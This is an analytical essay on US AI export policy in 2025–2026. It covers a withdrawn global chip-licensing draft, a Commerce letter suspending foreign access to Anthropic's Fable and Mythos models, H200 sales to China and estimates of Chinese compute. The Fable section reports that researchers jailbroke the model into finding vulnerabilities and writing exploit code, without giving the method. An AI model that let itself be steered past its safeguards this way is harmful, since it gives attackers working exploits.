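On 26 February 2026 the White House office that reviews regulations listed a new rule, "AI Action Plan Implementation", as pending. The Commerce Department had sent it to other agencies for comment, according to Reuters' *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*. On 5 March Bloomberg and Reuters each described the draft. The government never published it, so these accounts, which differ, are the main evidence of what it contained.

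The table compares Bloomberg's and Reuters' versions. Bloomberg's comes from three outlets that relayed it: Capital Brief's *US drafts rules requiring American approval for all AI chip exports worldwide*, Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* and the market-research firm TrendForce. Alper and Nellis wrote Reuters' version.

| Chips | Bloomberg | Reuters |
|---|---|---|
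| Up to about 1,000 | A fairly simple review, with some exemptions | Possibly a licence; an exemption if the exporter monitors the chips and the buyer's software stops them from forming a cluster |
| Up to 100,000 | Clearance before the licence application; possible site visits and disclosure of the business model | Assurances between governments |
| Up to 200,000 | The same | Possibly visits by US export officials as well |
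| About 200,000 or more | Security commitments from the host government and "matching" investment in American AI | Investment in American data centres or security guarantees |

Much of what Bloomberg and Reuters reported is consistent. Bloomberg counted in GB300s and Reuters wrote only of "chips", but the main thresholds agree, so both were probably using the same unit. The simple review Bloomberg described is also consistent with Reuters' report that even small orders might need a licence. Reuters appears to split the middle band, which Bloomberg described as a single band.

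Reuters and Bloomberg still conflict on two points. Reuters reported that the buyer's government would have to give assurances for orders of up to 100,000 chips, while Bloomberg reported that the government would be involved only in orders above 200,000. For the largest clusters, Bloomberg reported that the host country would have to offer both security and investment, while Reuters reported that either might be enough. The reporters may have seen different versions, since Commerce was still revising its ideas. In both accounts, the United States would have vetted every large cluster of American chips in the world.

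The draft was more permissive about quantity than the Diffusion Rule. At 60,000 TPP each, 200,000 GB300s total 12 billion TPP, about fifteen times the quota BIS had set for a middle-group country. If the GB300 is scored at 8 bits, like the H100, the ratio is still about ten. Neither account mentions a fixed national cap. Part of the difference reflects the industry's growth. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) gives the example of Nscale, a British company that had planned to supply Microsoft with computing from 200,000 GB300s. In Bloomberg's version, the top tier applied to chips one company owned in one country, so a company could have stayed below it by building in several countries.

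The 2026 draft would have restricted buyers in countries that had been nearly exempt in 2025, including Germany and Japan. Tom's Hardware points out that a buyer in either country would have needed U.S. government clearance for more than 1,000 GPUs. The draft did not restrict model weights.

The aim had also shifted. On 5 March the Commerce Department confirmed in a statement that it was discussing new rules and wanted to formalise the approach it had taken in its deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had both agreed to invest in the United States. Tom's Hardware reports that the Emirates had to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar they spent on their own. It calculates that similar terms would make American chips twice as expensive elsewhere. That overstates the cost, because the buyer would get an asset for the second dollar, but the buyer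 would still need to raise twice the money.

Saif Khan, a former Biden national-security official now at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Alper and Nellis that the rule could help stop chips from being diverted to China. But he called the licence requirements "overly broad" and worried that the administration meant them as "negotiation leverage with allies rather than for security". The terms partly support his concern. Site visits and monitoring would help keep a chip in Riyadh from reaching China, but Saudi investment in a data centre in Texas would not.

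In October 2023, BIS began requiring licences for chip exports to Saudi Arabia and the Emirates because it feared diversion. Without that rule, Commerce would have had far less to offer the two countries in 2025. Officials wanted foreign investment for other reasons, but the licence requirement gave them a means of demanding it. Of the links between earlier and later chip rules, this one best fits the slippery-slope objection, because a person could fully support the 2023 rule and still object to demanding investment from allies in exchange for chips.

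In the same statement of 5 March, the Commerce Department promised not to return to the Diffusion Rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". A White House official told Axios that the draft did not reflect the president's position on export controls (*Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House*, 2026). People who knew the draft's contents told Freifeld, also of Reuters, that it too seemed "quite burdensome". On 13 March the government's website listed the draft as withdrawn and gave no reason. A US official said it had always been a draft, while a former official attributed the withdrawal to disagreement within the administration. Three days after the withdrawal, according to the Fudan analysis, another part of the Commerce Department invited American companies to form groups that would sell complete packages of chips, models and software abroad.

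### The Mythos and Fable letter

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for computer security work. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent the company a letter requiring a licence before it gave either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times.

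The requirement also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. Because the company could not reliably check its users' nationality, it switched off both models for everyone.

The apparent cause was a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that researchers at Amazon had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models and found that several weaker ones, including Kimi K2.7 from China, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same code. If that is right, foreign attackers could get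 elsewhere whatever the order kept from them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but the claim is specific enough for others to check, and Lutnick's letter contained no evidence on the other side.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Mayer Brown, he cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a BIS regulation on exports that might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

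Lawyers doubted that either was enough. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, examines what a company exports when a foreigner types a question and a model answers it. BIS treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. But a release has to reveal the technology, and someone who uses Fable sees only the answers, never the weights or the code. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Mayer Brown notes that Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not yet have that power.

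The government would most likely reply that access might amount to a slow release of the technology through distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on many of another model's answers. The Harvard essay counters that the rules on deemed exports leave out the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code that people wrote. The regulation on military intelligence was also an odd basis for keeping the models from a Canadian. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's powers.

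Members of Congress raised similar concerns in a letter of 18 June, which said the order appeared to be "a significant new application of export control authorities" (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Kessler later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order beforehand and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process that Congress sets out in law.

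Lutnick ended the order in stages. In a second letter, on 26 June, he exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos. The letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), mentioned Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases for the models. On 30 June he lifted the requirement for both Mythos and Fable, 18 days after imposing it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Anthropic restored general access to Fable the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had been working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

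By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also stopped more harmless programming requests. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable future models, and staff and computing power for testing them. It presented some of these promises as a continuation of earlier work with the government, so the letter may not be the only reason for them. The promises outlasted the licence requirement. On 26 June another developer, which Mayer Brown does not name, agreed to a government request to release its new models first to a small group of partners, with no licence involved.

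The order went further than the Diffusion Rule by covering ordinary use over the internet and foreign employees of American companies, both of which BIS had chosen not to cover in 2025. But it applied to only one company and lasted less than three weeks. The Harvard essay points out that Commerce might have used the Diffusion Rule's category for model weights if BIS had not rescinded it. That category would not have reached ordinary users, but it had a published threshold and published exceptions, so the administration gave up those limits along with the control when it dropped the rule.

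The immediate cause of the letter was a report about what a new model could do, and Lutnick's statutory ground had been available since 2018, so the chip restrictions are hard to blame. Even if Congress had rejected every chip limit since 2022, he could have had much the same powers over Anthropic. The letter does weaken the common reassurance that export controls affect only foreigners abroad.

### An idea that came back and was dropped twice

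Critics of the controls can point out that worldwide chip licensing survived a change of government. Trump's Commerce Department called the Diffusion Rule an attack on innovation in May 2025, but by February 2026 it had drafted a rule that would have restricted Germany and Japan more tightly. The Biden administration's outlook can't explain this second attempt. Critics can argue that officials who already have the power to license chips will keep finding uses for it, and that in 2026 they used it partly to raise investment.

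Defenders can answer that no buyer ever had to comply with either system. The widest proposals attracted the most opposition, some of it from inside the White House, and shares in Nvidia and AMD fell by about 2% on news of the 2026 draft, according to Fudan's analysis. Volokh allows that proposals can mobilise opponents in this way. BIS's next measure was also much narrower. Its November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad came with a new licence requirement for five countries.

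The record since 2025 is therefore better evidence that officials will propose wider restrictions than that they will keep them. Officials withdrew both chip plans because they changed their minds. No court struck down either plan and Congress passed no law against them, so officials could bring worldwide licensing back with as little warning as they gave Anthropic.

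## Sales of the H20 and H200 to China, 2025 to 2026

While the Trump administration drafted and then dropped worldwide licensing, it also loosened the limits on China. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, which Nvidia had built to stay within the 2023 limits, and in July it allowed them again. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has 6.7 times the H20's TPP. Nvidia shipped some H200s under licence in 2026 and then stopped. Beijing probably let only tens of thousands of them into the mainland.

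### The H20 block

By early 2025 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s, worth more than $16 billion. The Institute for Progress (IFP) called on BIS to stop the shipments. It argued that the existing limits dated from a time when inference, or running a trained model, mattered little to the development of the best models. Newer models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 can use large amounts of compute for inference, and developers also run inference to produce training data. By IFP's figures, the H20 was 20% faster at inference than the H100, which China could not buy.

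IFP also made a legal argument based on a separate export rule, which forbids the sale of many chips, including some below the performance limits, for use in a Chinese "supercomputer" above a set size. IFP calculated that the three buyers could stay under that size only by spreading their order over about 500 data centres, with fewer than 2,700 H20s in each. Few companies would build that way, because AI data centres gain so much from scale. Shortly after IFP published this, Nvidia disclosed that the government had invoked the supercomputer rule against H20 exports. ITIF (2025), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, objected that Nvidia had designed the chip specifically to meet US requirements, and noted that the company reported a $5.5 billion charge.

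Officials blocked the H20 without changing any threshold, and the growing importance of inference gave them a reason that did not depend on earlier rules. But IFP wanted BIS to go further. One of its proposals, which it called "a natural extension of current export controls", was to restrict any data-centre chip packaged with the kind of high-bandwidth memory that BIS had restricted in December 2024. Critics of the controls worry about this kind of reasoning, in which one restriction is used to justify a wider one.

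The block on H20 sales lasted about three months. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that US officials had promised to grant licences for the chip, and in August Trump said the government would take 15% of the revenue from those sales. But few sales followed, because Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it.

### The decision to sell the H200

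IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) says the administration decided in November 2025 not to export a version of Blackwell rumoured to be called the B30A. On 8 December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China. PBS reported that the offer excluded Blackwell and its successor, Rubin. ARY News' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* quotes a person familiar with the matter who described the H200 as a compromise. Officials did not want to sell Blackwell, but they believed that selling no American chips would help Huawei sell its own.

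Trump also accused the Biden administration of making American companies spend billions of dollars on "degraded" products that nobody wanted, according to The National (2025). Nvidia had weakened the A800, H800 and H20 to satisfy US rules. But Chinese companies did want them, since three had ordered more than a million H20s.

### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into force on 15 January 2026. It kept the licence requirement but replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a chip qualifies if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 qualifies and AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies, while the GB300 exceeds both limits.

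In *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire writes that the new limit is 13 times what the US previously permitted. That is correct when measured from a TPP of 1,600, where the 2023 density test begins. The increase from the H20 to the H200 is about half as large.

To get case-by-case review, a seller has to do the following:

1. Show that the chip was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and report how many units American customers have received.
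2. Show that total exports of the chip to China and Macau will come to no more than half of what it has shipped for use in the United States since the chip's launch.
3. Certify that the sale will not delay any American order for advanced chips or use factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers.
4. Confirm that no military, intelligence or weapons user will get the chips, and describe how the buyer screens its own customers and guards its building.
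5. List the remote users the buyer intends to serve in China, Russia, Iran and five other countries, or with parent companies there.
6. Send every shipment through an independent laboratory in the United States, which confirms the chip's speed and memory, usually from a sample.

BIS can still refuse an application that meets all of these conditions.

The cap applies to each product separately. If Nvidia had sold 1.7 million H200s to American customers, it could sell 850,000 to China, and further American sales would raise that limit. A chip designed only for China, like the H20, would have no American sales and therefore a cap of zero.

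The laboratory test also lets the government charge for the export. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and a chip shipped straight from there to China would not pass through American customs. Because the chip enters the United States for the test, the government can collect an import tariff. Trump set the rate at 25% in the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). According to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, the tariff applies to chips not intended for use in the United States.

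The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggests that routing the chips through the United States may be a way around that ban. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), doubts that the arrangement would survive in court but thinks Nvidia and AMD are unlikely to sue, because they benefit from it. IAPS estimates that the charge could raise at most $6.75 billion, which implies a price of about $30,000 per chip.

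Under the conditions on remote use, a Chinese cloud company that buys H200s must keep prohibited users from renting them or accessing any algorithm trained on them. It also needs BIS's permission to give model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) calls the remote-access conditions a significant departure from BIS's long-held view that cloud access alone is not an export.

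So a rule that loosened the control on chips also extended government supervision to rentals and trained models. Officials could ask for this because the buyer needed a licence, much as they could ask Saudi Arabia for investment. But the new conditions bind only companies that choose to buy the chips, and those companies could not legally get them before.

The rule covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Exports to a Chinese company's data centre in Singapore still face a presumption of denial. McGuire points out that this stops Chinese companies from using American chips to compete with American cloud providers abroad, but also ensures that the chips are used inside China.

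Several analysts doubt that anyone could enforce the conditions. IAPS notes that the H200 has no "kill-switch", and that a buyer who has already received hundreds of thousands of chips may not care about losing the next order. McGuire says the likely buyers include Tencent, which the US Defense Department lists as a Chinese military company. CNAS suggests location verification to show whether a chip has moved, though that would not reveal who was using it remotely.

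The promise about American supply is also hard to check. CNAS writes that the H200 and Blackwell need the same TSMC production process and packaging, which were already short of capacity. But IFP found only weak public evidence that selling existing H200 stock at current prices would take chips from American buyers. The promise is therefore more credible for existing stock than for new production. McGuire concludes that a strict reading of the conditions would block most sales, while a loose one would address none of the original concerns.

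### What the sales could add to Chinese compute

The cap depends on how many chips American customers have bought, so analysts had to estimate it. According to the research group Epoch AI, Nvidia had sold 4.3 million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, by the end of 2025. CNAS assumed that two million of these were H200s and added AMD chips equivalent to another 97,000. It attributed 85% of the total, about 1.8 million, to American customers and halved that to get a cap of about 890,000.

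CNAS estimated that Chinese factories would produce the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026. This was the average of two forecasts, one of 300,000 Huawei 910C chips and one of 600,000 910Cs plus 100,000 of the newer 910D. Selling up to the cap would therefore add about 2.3 times China's expected domestic production.

IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* also gives a figure of about 890,000 chips and predicts that they will raise China's processing power by more than 250% over the projected 2026 baseline. McGuire expects one million H200s to raise the compute China installs that year by 250%, compared with relying on domestic chips alone. A 250% rise makes the new total three and a half times the old one. The table shows the Chinese supply that these percentages imply.

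| Estimate | Chips sold to China | Increase | Chinese supply without them, in H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Equivalent of 890,000 H200s | about 230% | 390,000 |
| IAPS | About 890,000 H200s or equivalents | over 250% | under 356,000 |
| McGuire, 2026 | 1 million H200s | 250% | 400,000 |
| McGuire, 2027, if the formula covered Blackwell | 2.5 million GB300s | over 1,000% | under 630,000 to 950,000 |

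McGuire counts more chips because he treats two million H200s as American sales, whereas CNAS treats two million as worldwide sales and subtracts the foreign share. IAPS reaches a higher percentage than CNAS with the same number of chips, so it must expect Chinese factories to produce less. Their agreement on 890,000 chips is weak confirmation, because the estimate of the cap in IAPS's memo on the licensing policy came from CNAS.

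The percentages depend heavily on Chinese production, which nobody outside China knows well. The IAPS memo cites an IFP range equivalent to 227,400 to 606,400 Hopper chips a year. 890,000 H200s would add about 390% to the low figure and about 147% to the high one. CFR has also considered a "very aggressive" assumption of two million Huawei chips in 2026, which would make the percentage much smaller. Even then, CFR argues, Huawei would remain far behind Nvidia.

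Analysts also differ on which chips to count. CNAS assumes that officials will license only the H200 and MI325X, the two chips that meet the rule's limits and are also subject to the tariff. If officials licensed every chip under the limits, including the H100, CNAS estimates that the total would be equivalent to 2.3 million H200s. CNAS expects the cap to stay nearly flat because American buyers have switched to newer chips, while IAPS expects it to grow by 150,000 chips a quarter at first.

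McGuire's GB300 figure is hypothetical, because no rule allows the sale. He applies the 50% formula to Blackwell, which implies that American customers would have bought five million GB300s. Half of that is 2.5 million, which would equal roughly 6.3 to 9.5 million H200s, since each GPU has 2.5 to 3.8 times the TPP of an H200. The jump from 250% to over 1,000% comes mostly from faster chips and larger American purchases, so officials could keep the same ratio and still let in several times as much compute.

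All of these estimates are ceilings, because they assume that China takes every chip the United States allows.

### Licences, shipments and Beijing's restrictions

China started restricting the H200 as soon as the United States allowed it. CNAS cites reports from January that Chinese customs authorities had told agents the chips could not enter the country, and that officials had told companies not to buy them "unless necessary". Beijing never published a formal ban, which left it free to let in as many or as few chips as it liked.

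By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Nvidia had delivered none. The department cleared more in July, including a unit of the telecoms manufacturer ZTE. Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). He meant shipments to both the mainland and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

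ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s that summer. Their US licences allowed up to 100,000 each, according to a Financial Times report cited in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). If the first ten companies all had the same allowance, the United States had approved about a million chips. But Beijing wanted buyers to keep the rest of their chips outside the mainland, to support Chinese chipmakers. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes a Chinese approval system similar to the American one, so buyers needed permission from both governments.

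BIS would license the chips only for users in China or Macau, while Beijing wanted most of them kept off the mainland. Sending them to Hong Kong largely met both conditions, because US export rules treat the city as part of China but it has its own customs border. Two people told Reuters in November that about 600,000 H200s were in storage there, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). By then, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

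Nvidia's reported sales suggest a much smaller trade. On 17 November Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter that ended on 25 October. She said it was no longer shipping them but gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At the $30,000 per chip implied by IAPS's estimate, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 H200s, while the reported stock in Hong Kong would have cost about $18 billion.

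If Kessler was right in July, nearly all of that stock arrived later. Nvidia may have shipped some of it outside the quarter or not yet counted it as sold, and some may have come through unlicensed dealers. The estimate of 600,000 may also be too high. Nvidia's figure is the safer one to use for licensed sales, because the company gave it to investors. By that figure, the H200s it sold in the quarter would add about a fifth to CNAS's estimate of China's domestic production for 2026, far less than the increases analysts had calculated from the cap.

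Chinese demand was strong. By the end of October a mainland seller was asking more than six million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules. But Chinese officials reportedly planned to approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, for training only, and wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference. For most of 2026, then, Beijing limited H200 imports more tightly than Washington did.

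### Permission as a slope

Permissions, like restrictions, can lead to wider ones. Someone who accepts sales of the H20 but opposes sales of Blackwell therefore has reason to ask whether the first makes the second more likely. McGuire argues that it does, because the January rule rests on the idea that China may buy older chips in proportion to American purchases, and nothing in that idea rules out chips more advanced than the H200. CNAS expects chipmakers to use the opening to push for exports of more advanced chips, and IAPS noted that no law prevented BIS from extending the policy to Blackwell and Rubin.

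Trump's explanation supports this worry. When he announced the H200 sales, he pointed out that Nvidia's American customers were already moving to Blackwell and would soon have Rubin. Once they have moved to Rubin, the same reasoning will apply to Blackwell. The practical work is also done, as in Volokh's camera example. BIS already has a cap, a testing procedure and a tariff, so it could admit faster chips by raising two numbers and extending the tariff to those chips.

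The US government allowed H200 sales to China five months after it allowed H20 sales, but there is little sign that the first decision led to the second. AsiaOne's report on the halt in shipments mentions a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Trump of turning export controls into a "bargaining chip" in negotiations with China. Either diplomacy or lobbying could explain both decisions.

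Approval of the H200 has not so far led to approval of Blackwell, the next step up. Trump refused to sell Blackwell to China before he allowed the H200, and his administration had still not licensed Blackwell sales there in late 2026. Congress is also close to banning such sales, which would make a further concession much harder.

The government defends the sales on commercial and strategic grounds. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Kessler said that controls "should evolve with changes in technology" and that H200 sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) argues in more detail that each sale takes money from Chinese chipmakers, pays for American research into the next generation and keeps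 Chinese AI companies dependent on American technology. ITIF opposes the 25% charge because it works against these aims.

Chinese officials kept H200s out to protect their own chipmakers, so they evidently agree with the first part of this argument, that the chips would take sales from companies such as Huawei. Their response weakens the last part, that Chinese companies would become dependent on American chips, because a government that rations imports to avoid dependence is unlikely to allow it. CNAS suspects that Beijing wants to be able to cut off American chips once Chinese ones are good enough.

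How far the United States has loosened its controls also depends on what the H200 is compared with. It is a large improvement on the H20. But in mid-2023 Chinese companies could freely buy the H800, whose TPP matched the best chip Nvidia sold anywhere. In 2026 they needed a licence to buy the H200, which had between a quarter and two-fifths of the GB300's TPP. CNAS similarly argues that if American compute keeps tripling each year while exports to China stay fixed, the American lead will grow despite the sales. An official who later proposed selling Blackwell could therefore accurately say that China would still be a generation behind. McGuire would object that the sale could increase the compute China installs in a year more than tenfold.

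## What Chinese developers and Beijing did under the controls

The dispute over how many H200 chips to sell was part of a wider disagreement about what the United States gains by keeping compute from China at all. Supporters of the controls expect AI to become decisive within a few years and want China to have as few chips as possible when it does. Opponents expect a longer contest and think the controls are helping Huawei replace Nvidia. After four years of controls, Chinese developers are short of chips, but their best models are only months behind the American ones.

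### The case for denying compute

In April 2025, Anthropic asked BIS to keep and strengthen the AI Diffusion Rule. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) predicted "powerful AI" as soon as late 2026 or 2027, meaning systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone for weeks. Anthropic expected the first country to build them to gain "a decisive strategic advantage". If that is right, even a short delay is valuable, because it could cover the years that matter most. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a similar argument in an essay that January.

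Anthropic's comment relied on scaling laws, the finding that a model's performance improves predictably with its size, training data and training compute. It cited an estimate that by 2027 countries confined to older chips could pay ten times as much to train a model. Anthropic also warned about weapons. In its own tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave better advice than earlier models on key steps towards a biological weapon, though it still made critical errors. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the controls because they hold back its Chinese competitors.

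Compute also matters after training. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief from a law-and-economics think tank, quotes the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who argues that a trained model does almost nothing until someone runs it on a large scale. The economic and military gains come from running it, which takes a great many chips. On this view, the controls could work even if China copied the best American model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) likewise argued that the more important American lead was in total compute, though it expected Chinese models to match American ones that year.

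### The case against

Nvidia's Jensen Huang told Trump that the United States is better off if China depends on American-designed chips than if it has none, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). ITIF later defended the H200 sales on similar grounds, because each sale takes money from Chinese chipmakers. Without American chips, Chinese developers also write their programs for Huawei's software, and Washington loses any influence it had over them. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said he wanted to sell China enough chips that its developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack". The remark angered Chinese officials, who told developers not to buy the H20.

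Nvidia has lost market share in China. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that the company had at least 90% of the Chinese AI chip market before 2023. By 2025 Chinese chips had 41%, about half of it Huawei's. Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Forkast reports that Huang said in May 2026 that Nvidia had "largely conceded" China to Huawei. Huawei is also looking for buyers in countries such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

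IFP answers Huang by arguing that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand at home, let alone abroad, and that Beijing will create demand for Chinese chips whatever the United States sells. The second argument has held up well, because Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 and then rationed the H200.

China's chip programme also predates the controls. China adopted a plan in 2014 to lead every major part of the semiconductor industry by 2030, and Huawei launched its Ascend AI chips in 2019, three years before the first American limit on AI chips. But Chan thinks US policy made the effort far more urgent. He points to the first Trump administration's measures against Huawei and to the rules of 2022 and 2023, after which Chinese officials sought self-sufficiency across the whole supply chain. He concludes that the controls slow Chinese AI now but may speed up Chinese chipmaking later.

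The technology writer Ben Thompson, as summarised by ICLE, argues that while China can buy from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, a war that destroyed them would hurt China too. Cutting China off removes that reason for restraint. Thompson would keep the controls on chipmaking machines but let China buy finished chips, which would preserve its dependence on Taiwan while making it hard for Huawei to catch up.

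Much of this dispute depends on when powerful AI arrives. Patel expects the restrictions to help China win in the long run "unless AI does something in the short-term". If powerful AI arrives in 2027, Huawei's output in 2035 hardly matters. If it takes another decade or more, China has time to build its own chip industry, which the sales Nvidia lost will have helped to pay for. Forecasts of AI differ widely, but Chinese chip output is easier to estimate.

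### How many chips China can make

Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950DT, performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That gives it a TPP of 8,000, half the H100's and a fifth of a GB300 GPU's at the same precision. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips of all kinds in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. In total processing power, Huawei's chips would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's would equal 23 million.

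The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million foreign HBM stacks before the American restriction of December 2024 took effect, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Epoch estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips contain Chinese-made HBM, while 510,000 use stockpiled or smuggled HBM and 750,000 use a slower kind of memory. The slower memory is better suited to the first stage of answering a user, when the model processes the request, than to the second, when it generates the reply.

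| Epoch's scenario | Huawei's output, in H100s | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all kinds of memory | 880,000 | under 4% |
| 2026, Chinese-made HBM only | about 120,000 | about 0.5% |
| 2028, Chinese-made HBM only | about 1 million | about 1% |
| 2028, plus ten times as much smuggled HBM | about 11 million | about 11% |
| 2030, very fast growth in Chinese HBM | 12 to 18 million | 12 to 18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

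The rows for Chinese-made HBM understate what Huawei could produce without foreign memory because they leave out the chips that use slower memory, which a Chinese company can also supply. Adding those chips would bring the 2026 figure to about 500,000 H100s, or 2% of Nvidia's output. Even on its "very aggressive" assumptions, CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts Huawei at only 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

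According to Chan, the bottleneck is the factories that make the chips. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, cannot buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, so it has to pattern each layer several times with older machines. This spoils more chips and raises the cost of the rest. SMIC and other Chinese factories aim to increase their output of advanced wafers fivefold within a year or two.

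The controls behind both bottlenecks, on machines and memory, would hold Huawei back even if Nvidia could sell freely in China, which supports Thompson's position. But Huawei's low output also means Chinese buyers can't replace the Nvidia chips Washington withholds, so the limits on finished chips still have an effect.

Some forecasters are more optimistic about China. Forkast cites a projection by Bernstein Research that Chinese chipmakers will supply 55% of the country's demand in 2027, up from 17% in 2023, and more than 100% in 2028. This conflicts with Epoch less than it seems, because Bernstein compares Chinese output with Chinese demand, while Epoch compares it with Nvidia's worldwide output. China could meet its own demand for chips and still have far less compute than the United States.

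Epoch's figure for 2026 is also more than twice the one CNAS used to estimate the effect of H200 sales. If Epoch is right, selling up to the cap would roughly double China's new supply for the year, rather than more than triple it.

### China's share of the world's compute

Since 2022, about 72% of the world's new AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, less than any one of the biggest American cloud companies, and that their share had been falling.

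The ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute, though the true number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Counting the smuggled chips would raise the Chinese share to 7 or 8%.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX data centre in Tennessee that Epoch ranks as the world's largest.

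Money explains part of the gap. Chan notes that Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone and the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned $650 billion for 2026. Epoch finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Chinese companies would probably have bought more chips without the controls, but they could not have matched American spending.

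### Building models with fewer chips

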